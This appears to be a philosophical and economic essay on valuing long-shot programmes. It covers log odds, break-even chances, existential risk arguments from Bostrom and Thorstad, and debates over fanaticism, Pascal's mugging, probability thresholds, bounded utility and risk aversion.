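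A subtler mistake is to treat a best guess about difficulty as if it were certain. Suppose the rest of the world will put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem before it is too late, the best guess is that solving it takes 1,100, and a group of volunteers could add 200. If that guess were certain, the volunteers would turn failure into success and could credit their effort with the full value of the solution.

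But if the true figure could be up to a hundred times lower or higher than 1,100, the model gives a 49% chance that the world will solve the problem without the volunteers and a 49% chance that it will remain unsolved even with them. The volunteers make the difference in the remaining 2%, or ln(1.2)/ln(10,000). If the guess were accurate to within a factor of three, their added chance would be about 8%. For a fixed amount of other people's work inside the range, the added chance is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude the range spans.

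People who call for a big push on a problem generally accept that it might be solved without them or stay unsolved despite them. Still, a slogan such as "everything depends on us" encourages volunteers to overestimate their influence. A moderate fatalism is more accurate. Volunteers can expect that their work will probably not decide the outcome and still do it, because a small added chance of something very valuable is enough to justify the effort.

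Relying on a best guess can also make people give up too soon. If the best guess were 5,000 researcher-years, with the same hundredfold uncertainty in each direction, the volunteers would still add a 2% chance of success, even though they would bring the total to only 1,200.

### When a low chance counts against a programme

In all these calculations, the added chance depends on how much work people have done or will do, and a low probability of success does not reduce it. There is a serious argument that it often should. It uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so that a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1/99. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

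L = ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose that a given piece of work raises the log odds by a fixed amount s, whatever they were before. For a small s, the probability rises by about

added chance ≈ P(1 − P) × s

because P(1 − P) is the rate at which probability changes with log odds. At P = 50% this factor is 0.25, and at P = 1% it is 0.0099, so the same work adds some 25 times more to the even chance than to the long shot. A shift of 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105, has these effects:

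| Chance before | Chance after | Added chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 points |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 points |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 points |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 points |

The university notes *Logistic Regression, Part II* describe the same pattern in statistics, where adding one unit of log odds changes a probability only slightly near 0 or 1 and much more in the middle. Extra effort therefore adds little to the chance of success when success is either very unlikely or nearly certain. Some people who expect to fail measure their progress in log odds, which they call "dignity", but the expected value of their work depends on the probability itself.

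The assumption of a fixed shift is plausible when many separate influences decide an outcome and the new effort is only one of them. In a campaign for a law, for example, a few more meetings with legislators may tip a close vote, but they will rarely matter if the sponsors are forty votes short. A research programme with a 1% chance of success may be in a similar position if it needs five unlikely things to go right and the extra researcher can help with only one.

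The model of unknown difficulty can instead favour adding effort to the plan that is less likely to succeed. Before anyone starts on the problem that needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, a plan for about 11 of them has a 1% chance of success, while a plan for 316 has a 50% chance. One more researcher-year raises the small plan's chance by about 30 times as much as the large one's. The small plan's chance is low only because it includes so little work, and more work would raise it. A funder should therefore ask why a programme's chance of success is low before counting that against it.

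We can combine the two ideas by assuming that equal proportional increases in effort shift the log odds of success equally. If P is the probability of success, one more researcher then raises it by an amount proportional to P(1 − P) divided by the number of researchers in the field. A newcomer adds as much to a long shot at 1% as to a programme at 50% if the long shot's field is about 25 times smaller. If the long shot has 10 researchers and the programme has 1,000, a newcomer adds about four times as much to the long shot.

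A single probability can also hide how open the outcome is. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers someone who puts the chance that humanity will flourish at 10%. That person may think the outcome depends on what people do, or may be about 90% sure that humanity is doomed and fairly sure that, if it isn't, it will flourish whatever people do. The second view leaves much less to influence. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 90% chance that the probability is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99%. The average is still about 10%, but a small increase in the log odds would add only about one-fiftieth as much as it would to an open 10% chance. With less extreme numbers, Forethought finds that efforts to improve humanity's prospects of flourishing look about half as promising.

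In the earlier example, a funder's budget would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82% for a safe programme, or from 1% to 4% for a long shot. The log odds rise by 0.13 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the example implies that the money has about eleven times as much effect on the long shot. If the money raised the long shot's log odds by only 0.13, its chance of success would rise from 1% to 1.14%. With a prize of 1,000, the expected gain would be 1.4, less than the safe programme's 2. To prefer the long shot, the funder needs a specific reason to think that money has more effect there, such as a promising method that nobody has yet paid to test.

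## How much does the size of the possible loss count?

Suppose a funder has good reason to think that its money would raise a long shot's chance of success by one percentage point. That could be far more than enough to justify the money or far too little, depending on what people would lose if the programme failed. An effort pays for itself when its added chance multiplied by the stakes exceeds its cost, or in other words when

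added chance > cost ÷ stakes.

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. If a programme aims to prevent a loss, the stakes are the size of that loss, so doubling the loss halves the break-even chance.

### An ordinary loss and a catastrophic one

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values each death prevented at $14.2 million for analyses set in 2025. Figures of this kind reflect what many people together would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If a council could spend $1 million on a new road layout that might prevent one death, the spending would break even at about a 7% chance of preventing it (1 ÷ 14.2).

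A pandemic causes a much larger loss. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) projected that deaths, illness, mental health problems and lost output would cost the United States about $16 trillion. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (Institute for Progress, 2022) used later data and also estimated about $16 trillion, with a range from $10 trillion to $22 trillion. Spending $1 million to prevent a $16 trillion loss breaks even if the chance of success is one in 16 million.

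Nobody can tell a chance of one in 16 million from no chance, so almost any cheap project seems to pass the test. The test is more useful for expensive projects. According to CBS News, Cutler and Summers put the cost of testing and tracing 30 million Americans a week for a year at roughly $100 billion. The program would break even by cutting the expected loss by 0.6%, or by 1% if the pandemic cost only $10 trillion. They expected it to save nearly $3 trillion, which is about 19% of the expected loss and about thirty times the break-even amount.

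The break-even chance leaves out opportunity cost. If the same money would return thirty times its cost elsewhere, the required chance is thirty times higher. A $100 billion vaccine programme competing with testing for the same funds would therefore have to cut the expected loss by 19%.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of national income annually if the spending removed the whole risk, or a tenth as much if it removed only a tenth. For comparison, Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of its national income during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.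 In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of national income a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

### Bostrom's case for putting extinction first

Some philosophers think that future generations account for nearly all of the possible loss. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everybody. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

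The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this thought into a rule for setting priorities. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth early, or to destroy its potential permanently. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he compares reducing such risks with speeding up technological progress. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reaching that future ten years sooner gains ten years of it, while raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains 1% of a billion years, or ten million. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts. He later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

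Bostrom addressed the first conclusion to people who judge outcomes by their total welfare and are not averse to risk. Someone who gives less weight to future lives need not accept it. Maxipok also treats every future without an existential catastrophe as good enough. If some of those futures would be far better than others, improving the future could matter as much as preventing such a catastrophe. Forethought shares Bostrom's concern for the distant future but disputes the rule.

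When the stakes are this large, the break-even chance of success is close to zero. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives the example of a future that could hold 10^52 people living good lives. By that figure, a 1 in 10^40 chance of securing the future would be worth a trillion lives. Whether anyone should act on such a small chance is part of the debate over fanaticism, the view that any chance is worth taking if the prize is large enough.

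### Why the stakes cancel between rival programmes

People often argue for a particular programme by describing the catastrophe it aims to prevent. But the same description supports every other programme against that catastrophe equally well. Let L be the size of the loss. Suppose one programme adds a chance a₁ of preventing it at a cost of c₁, while another adds a₂ at a cost of c₂. Their expected gains per dollar are a₁L/c₁ and a₂L/c₂. When we divide the first by the second, L disappears:

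(a₁/c₁) ÷ (a₂/c₂).

Only the added chance per unit of cost decides which programme ranks higher.

Two imaginary programmes to prevent the next pandemic would each cost $1 billion. One, a long shot, would try to develop a vaccine against a whole family of viruses and would raise the chance of preventing the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The other would detect outbreaks early and raise that chance by 0.5 points.

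| Size of the loss | Vaccine: expected gain per dollar | Early detection: expected gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $1 trillion | $1 | $5 |
| $16 trillion | $16 | $80 |

If the loss would be $100 billion, neither programme is worth its cost. At $1 trillion the vaccine breaks even, and at $16 trillion it returns sixteen times its cost. Early detection returns five times as much per dollar as the vaccine in every row. A loss of $16 trillion instead of $1 trillion would therefore be a much stronger reason to work on pandemics, but it wouldn't be a reason to choose the vaccine over early detection.

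A large possible loss can therefore justify entering a field without justifying any particular long shot in it. It can also justify funding more programmes in the field. If a funder facing a $16 trillion loss has enough money for both programmes, and no option outside the field is a better use of it, the funder should pay for the vaccine as well.

We can ignore the stakes when comparing programmes only if the programmes would prevent the same loss. A remote shelter for a few thousand people might prevent extinction without preventing most of the deaths, so a follower of Parfit would value it more, relative to a vaccine, than someone who counts only present lives. Programmes can also have different side benefits. For example, early detection might help with ordinary influenza, which is a reason to prefer it even if it adds no more than the vaccine to the chance of preventing a pandemic.

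### Thorstad's challenge to astronomical stakes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high estimates of the danger this century weaken Bostrom's case, though they may seem to strengthen it. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the astronomer Martin Rees has given even odds of civilisation collapsing by then.

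His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth another V. So

V = (1 − r)(v + V), and therefore V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

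Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

Removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) gains v, one century's worth of value, however high the risk r is. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future being protected is also likely to be shorter, and these two effects cancel exactly.

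The case for reducing a high risk is even weaker if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points. Removing 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

A century of human life is still enormously valuable, and Jones's calculation relies only on the lives of people alive today. But that value is limited, so a small chance of securing it is worth correspondingly little. Thorstad points out that cutting this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. His model doesn't affect how programmes against extinction rank against each other. Each unit of added chance of getting humanity through the century is worth v/r, whether a programme protects people from asteroids or engineered viruses, so v/r again cancels when programmes are compared.

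More generous assumptions raise the gain less than one might expect. When the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains half of v if the value of a century grows linearly, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of the number of centuries. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century gains only five-ninths of v in the original model.

### A temporary time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the present danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations passing through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology and before they learn to control it. If the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level s, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

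fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, and it can't exceed v. The second part multiplies the added chance of getting through all N centuries by the value of the safe future beyond them. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, when the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes, the formula gives these gains:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
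|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The gain can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In that case, reducing today's risk can again be more valuable when that risk is higher. If the danger lasts two centuries, the second part of the formula grows with r until r reaches 50%.

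Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. International unity, for instance, might lead decision-makers to consider everyone's interests instead of one country's. Decision-makers in a country with 5% of the world's population would then consider twenty times as many people, and those in the two largest countries, which each have over 15%, would consider less than seven times as many. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a far larger change. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model more seriously. In it, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. But in the model, the risk comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources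 in the best way.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the period of danger. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, humanity faces the risk from superintelligent AI only once, rather than every century. If humanity survives the transition, a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other existential risks. If that is right, the stakes of the two programmes would no longer cancel, because making AI safe would protect later centuries too and so could be worth more than an equal reduction in the risk from asteroids.

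Thorstad's doubts do not rule out a short time of perils, and even someone who thinks one fairly unlikely may have reason to act on the possibility. If the most favourable case in the table has a 10% probability, it contributes 16v to the expected gain, while the constant-risk model gives only 0.1v. In a comment on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that a very large future population is not vanishingly unlikely.

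Another commenter there, Trammell, defends donations to asteroid monitoring. He cites an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that such donations do more than twice as much good in the long term as the best global health charity does in the short term. Karthik Tadepalli objects that most people who share this concern for the future put their effort into AI, where the evidence is quite different. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about asteroids, each AI programme still needs its own evidence. A third commenter, David T, adds that if AI is a serious danger in the near term, asteroid monitoring may protect only the next few decades.

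### Attempts that do harm

Asteroid deflection also shows how a safety programme could backfire, because a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Thorstad reports that Ord and other leading writers on extinction think research on deflection would be a bad idea, because people would probably use the technology for mining and war, which are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

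If an attempt adds a chance a of preventing a loss and a chance b of causing it, its net gain is

(a − b) × stakes − cost.

When b is larger than a, a larger possible loss makes the attempt worse. In a long shot, a is small, so even a small b can exceed it. A programme with one chance in a thousand of preventing a catastrophe does harm on balance if it has two chances in a thousand of causing one.

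False reassurance can turn a partial success into a loss. Suppose a town builds a flood wall that halves the yearly chance of a flood from 4% to 2%. If residents feel safe and put three times as much property behind it, the expected yearly damage rises by half, because a flood is half as likely but would do three times as much damage.

A programme may also divert effort from a better plan. The opportunity cost already covers the funder's own money, but more is lost if other donors stop giving because they think someone is dealing with the problem.

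### Could partial success make failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that some efforts to make AI safe could enlarge the disaster they are trying to prevent. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. Without it she would break a few bones, and with it she might fall to her death. Similarly, a safety measure that prevents an AI system's early failures may let the system become more powerful before it finally fails. The argument has four premises:

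- A safety failure will certainly occur. For AI, they define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Sterilising surgical instruments is not a counterexample, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous with time.

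A little algebra shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a safety measure has a probability q of preventing failure for good. If it doesn't, it postpones the failure and multiplies the damage by k. The expected damage falls only if (1 − q)k < 1, or

q > 1 − 1/k.

If the delay makes failure ten times worse, the measure needs more than a 90% chance of preventing failure to be worthwhile. With a 5% chance, it is worthwhile only if the delay makes failure less than about 5% worse. But if failure would already be as bad as possible, delay can't make it worse, so any chance of preventing it is a gain. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a fall gets no worse once the climber is high enough to die, but they doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, since a system might enslave or torture people forever.

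Optimists deny that AI safety is certain to fail. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control gets ever harder while random damage remains easy, and that a system will have lapses even if its safety improves as its danger grows. They also reject the idea that even a tiny chance of avoiding extinction justifies safety work, because they expect AI's capacity for harm to grow faster than people's ability to steer it towards good outcomes. Their arguments give reason to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they do not show that failure is certain. As with the time of perils, the outcome depends on whether the risk falls quickly enough. If the chance of failure were 1% this year and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 2%.

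Holists consider all the consequences, including the benefits of AI before it fails and what people learn from failures. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the authorities can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. The authors accept this conclusion but doubt that AI is so simple, since a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and apparent safety might attract funding that speeds up development. Both effects are possible, but deciding whether a particular measure does harm requires evidence that it would have them, not just the size of the first failure.

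Mitigators try to make failure less damaging. The authors think the same problems of fallibility and control limit this approach too, but they accept some forms of it. Handles fixed to the cliff would let the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell. They might reduce the expected injury even though they increased the expected height.

A reader commenting on an online posting of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objects that it overlooks the main safety measure its critics want, a pause or halt in AI development. A pause would keep the climber near the ground, so the third premise would not apply. The paper does list bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from its argument.

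## Can a chance of success be too small to act on?

Many people who accept expected value for ordinary choices refuse to follow it when the chance of securing a vast future is 1 in 10^40. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this worry Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom's paper of the same name (2009) presented it as a dialogue.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal refuses. He thinks he has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back and a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, so raising the offer doesn't help the mugger. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The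 mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have kept his wallet by sticking to his first reply. If a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less likely to be kept, no promise is large enough to justify handing the wallet over. That is a good reason to refuse real muggers, but it doesn't help when the small chance comes from a more serious source, such as a physical theory that is probably false.

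Fanaticism is the general view behind Pascal's decision. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it roughly as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be has to accept this, because V only needs to exceed v/ε. For a one-in-a-trillion chance to be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, it must be a chance of saving more than 10^15 lives.

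### Small chances that people act on every day

Most long shots in research don't involve fanaticism. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has one chance in 1,000 of burning down each year. Its owner may well pay $400 a year for insurance, although the policy pays out $300 a year on average. Over fifty years the chance of a fire is about 5%, so she will probably never make a claim. The example shows that people take a 5% chance seriously when a lot depends on it. It doesn't prove that a research funder should back a long shot, because the owner is avoiding a risk and the funder is taking one.

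People also act on much smaller chances when each action is one of many. Suppose a seat belt has one chance in 10 million of saving the driver's life on any one trip. Over 50,000 trips, that comes to one chance in 200. If fastening the belt takes five seconds, drivers together spend about 19 months fastening belts for each life saved, and the person saved may live for decades.

A vote can be worth casting for a similar reason. Suppose a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 20 million residents. The total benefit is $2 billion, so the vote is worth $200 in expectation. Nearly all of that goes to other people, so a voter who cared only about her own $100 would be better off staying at home.

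| Action | Chance that this action decides the outcome | Chance for the whole effort |
|---|---|---|
| Insuring a house for a year | 1 in 1,000 | About 5% over fifty years |
| Fastening a seat belt once | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 over a lifetime |
| Casting one vote | 1 in 10 million | About even for the candidate |
| Funding research that is probably physically impossible | 1 in 10^100 | Still minute |

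The figures are illustrative, but the last row differs in kind from the two above it. One researcher among thousands may add only a millionth to the chance of preventing a pandemic, yet together they may have a fair chance of preventing it. If each of them gave up because her own share was tiny, that chance would be lost. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* defends causes that critics dismiss as muggings by comparing them to voting. The comparison holds only if the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of success, which its members still have to show.

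Wilkinson's main example belongs in the last row. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bed nets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Such computers might allow blissful lives to go on for ever if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. Even if the chance that her money brings this about is one in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value.

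### A chain of good trades

Even if refusing that donation seems easy, it is hard to say how small a chance of success must be before one should refuse. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and with each further offer he multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

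| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good, since it gives her ten times as much life and lowers her chance of getting it by one part in a thousand. But after 50,000 trades, she has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

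She has three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles has to allow at least one of them. She can be reckless, which in their terminology is nearly the same as being fanatical, and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. She can be timid and turn down some trade, which means that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or she can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. She would then have to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

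The chain also works with other prizes, such as lives saved, and with other numbers, including much smaller steps, as long as a large enough prize always makes up for a small enough fall in the odds.

Giving up transitivity makes a person easy to exploit. Someone who prefers every ticket to the one before it, but the first to the last, would pay a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, and could then be led through the same trades and charged again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave that option to other writers and focus on the choice between timidity and recklessness.

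Timidity seems natural in everyday cases. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, gives the example of borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win. But he adds that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It is hard to find a rule that forbids the loan but allows the trip to the shops.

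Timidity also conflicts with very plausible judgements about saving lives. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. A timid person might say that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now suppose a win instead has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely better. It is better again if the two numbers are 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the ticket has a 9.9% chance (99% of 10%) of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody, yet the timid person said that such a chance was no better than the original ticket.

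### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the more plausible view because denying it leads to these and similar problems. He argues that anyone who denies it must turn down attractive trades, rank some gambles inconsistently or change the ranking over absurdly small differences in probability, and let events in ancient Egypt affect decisions today. Often, they must also rank two gambles differently from how they already know they would if they learned more. His argument doesn't rely on expected value theory, which a critic could simply reject.

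He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, since people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate is one in a million. Many people also regard an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. This is a fair reason to distrust a gut reaction to a probability of one in 10^100. But the devil's later trades depend on amounts like 10^50,000 happy years, and nobody has reliable intuitions about those either.

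Fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every outcome is finite. Whatever she wins, someone who maximizes expected value should want to trade it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that, even without expected value theory, a fanatic can construct a similar gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

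Fanatics would also lose interest in ordinary long shots. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a guaranteed century of life, the same chance of an endless life must be better too. So any chance of infinite value beats any finite good. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, adds that nobody can be certain infinite value is impossible to achieve, so fanatics should spend their time looking for slight differences in the odds of achieving it. A vaccine programme with a 5% chance of success would then matter mainly for its effect on those odds. This gives people who want to fund vaccines a reason to look for a less extreme view.

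### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a funder would ignore the mugger and the positronium research but could still back a programme whose chance of success was 5%, or even one in 1,000.

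However, the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose a vaccine programme will test 10,000 candidate molecules, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of working. If only one can work, the programme has a 5% chance of success. But each molecule's chance falls below the threshold, so a funder who ignores each of them would treat the programme's chance as zero.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having people list the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two ends of the list, except to break ties. The many ways of finding a vaccine then count together, so the rule no longer ignores the 5% chance. But the threshold still creates a sharp cutoff. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. The original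 problem also remains just above the threshold, where a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain good if the prize is large enough. Letting the threshold be vague might make the cutoff less sharp.

The repair also doesn't specify whose chance people should compare with the threshold. Suppose $10 million would raise a programme's chance of success by one percentage point. A foundation that gives the whole sum raises the chance by far more than the threshold of one in 100,000. If 10,000 donors give $1,000 each, each adds only about one in a million. Under this rule, every donor should ignore the programme, even though their combined gifts would have the same effect as the foundation's. Similarly, the driver should never fasten her belt if she considers each trip separately, but always should if she considers all the trips in her life together.

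The sensible answer is to apply the threshold to the whole policy or the whole group's effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to defend discarding small probabilities against objections like these, and its test cases include bike helmets and seat belts. But a threshold applied this way excludes much less than its supporters may hope. According to a *Summary* of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without defeating the case for prioritizing the distant future. A threshold gives people no reason to stop working together to prevent a catastrophe if their combined effort has a real chance of success.

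### A ceiling on utility

Another way to stop the mugger is to limit how much any prize can count. Economists use "utility" for the number a person assigns to an outcome when comparing gambles, and it need not rise in proportion to the good done. Suppose the utility of saving x lives is x/(x + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

| Choice | Expected number of lives saved | Expected utility |
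|---|---|---|
| Save 1 person for certain | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1% chance of saving 1,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Save 1 million for certain | 1 million | 0.5 |
| 1% chance of saving 1 billion | 10 million | 0.01 |

With this formula, a chance below about one in a million is never better than saving one life for certain. A long shot loses only when its prize is close to the ceiling. The formula hardly affects long shots with modest prizes, so the 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is still ten times better than saving one.

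The two halves of the table show one of the inconsistencies that Wilkinson objects to. The second pair of choices is the first pair with every number of lives multiplied by a million, but the ranking is reversed. A supporter of the ceiling can reply that it is meant to produce this reversal, because people should be more cautious when they could save a million lives for certain than when they could save one.

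The ranking's dependence on the distant past is harder to defend. Suppose the formula counts all the good lives there have ever been, and historians discover a billion more from long ago. After this discovery, saving a million people for certain adds about 0.000001 to the total utility, and the 1% chance of saving a billion adds about 0.000005. The long shot has become five times better than the safe choice because of people whom nobody can help or harm. This is the problem of ancient Egypt, and Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about remote galaxies. It would be strange if greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people hardly mattered because wonderful things had happened far away.

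A ceiling doesn't even prevent people from pursuing remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life has always been good, though they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a dreadful past. If the reports are true, the world is already near the ceiling, and benefits to everyone alive would add almost no value. So the citizens may do better, by their own standard, to fund a project that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

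### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates how good an outcome is from how a person feels about risk. In her theory, a chance p of a prize with utility u, and nothing otherwise, is worth

r(p) × u

where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. Someone with r(p) = p² treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%, and a 5% chance as if it were 0.25%. She will give up a certain good for a 5% chance of a prize only if the prize is 400 times as good, whereas 20 times would be enough for someone who maximises expected value.

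This can change decisions about ordinary research, such as the earlier choice between a safe programme and a long shot. If we judge each programme separately with r(p) = p², raising the safe programme's chance of success from 80% to 82% gains (0.82² − 0.80²) × 100 = 3.24, and raising the long shot's from 1% to 4% gains (0.04² − 0.01²) × 1,000 = 1.5. The safe programme is now ahead, whereas expected value favoured the long shot by 30 to 2. A single calculation covering both programmes also favours the safe one, if their successes are independent.

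But risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent fanaticism. The long shot is again the better choice if its prize is above 2,160, and for any chance above zero, some prize is large enough to outweigh a guaranteed good. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory avoids recklessness only if utility also has a ceiling, or if r is so extreme that it amounts to a threshold. So the theory helps most with chances of a few per cent, where people need the least help.

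Risk aversion can also favour a long shot when the aim is to prevent a disaster. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of safety rises from 99.8% to 99.9%, and with r(p) = p² this improvement counts for twice its expected value. If a programme would instead cut the chance of disaster from 98% to 97%, the improvement counts for only a twentieth of its expected value. Both programmes will probably make no difference, but a risk-averse person should be much keener on the first, because it protects a good outcome she can almost count on, while the second is a gamble on escaping a bad outcome she already expects.

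### Uncertainty about the theories themselves

Few people are certain which of these theories is right, and that uncertainty may favour fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99% sure that she should ignore chances below one in a trillion, and gives fanaticism the remaining 1%. She can save a billion people, or take one chance in 10^15 of saving 10^30. Under fanaticism, the gamble is worth 10^15 lives. Weighted by her 1% credence, it is still worth 10^13, far more than a billion. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues similarly in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that fanaticism wins. Beckstead and Thomas had found that anyone who uses expected utility to choose between theories and gives recklessness any credence must act recklessly.

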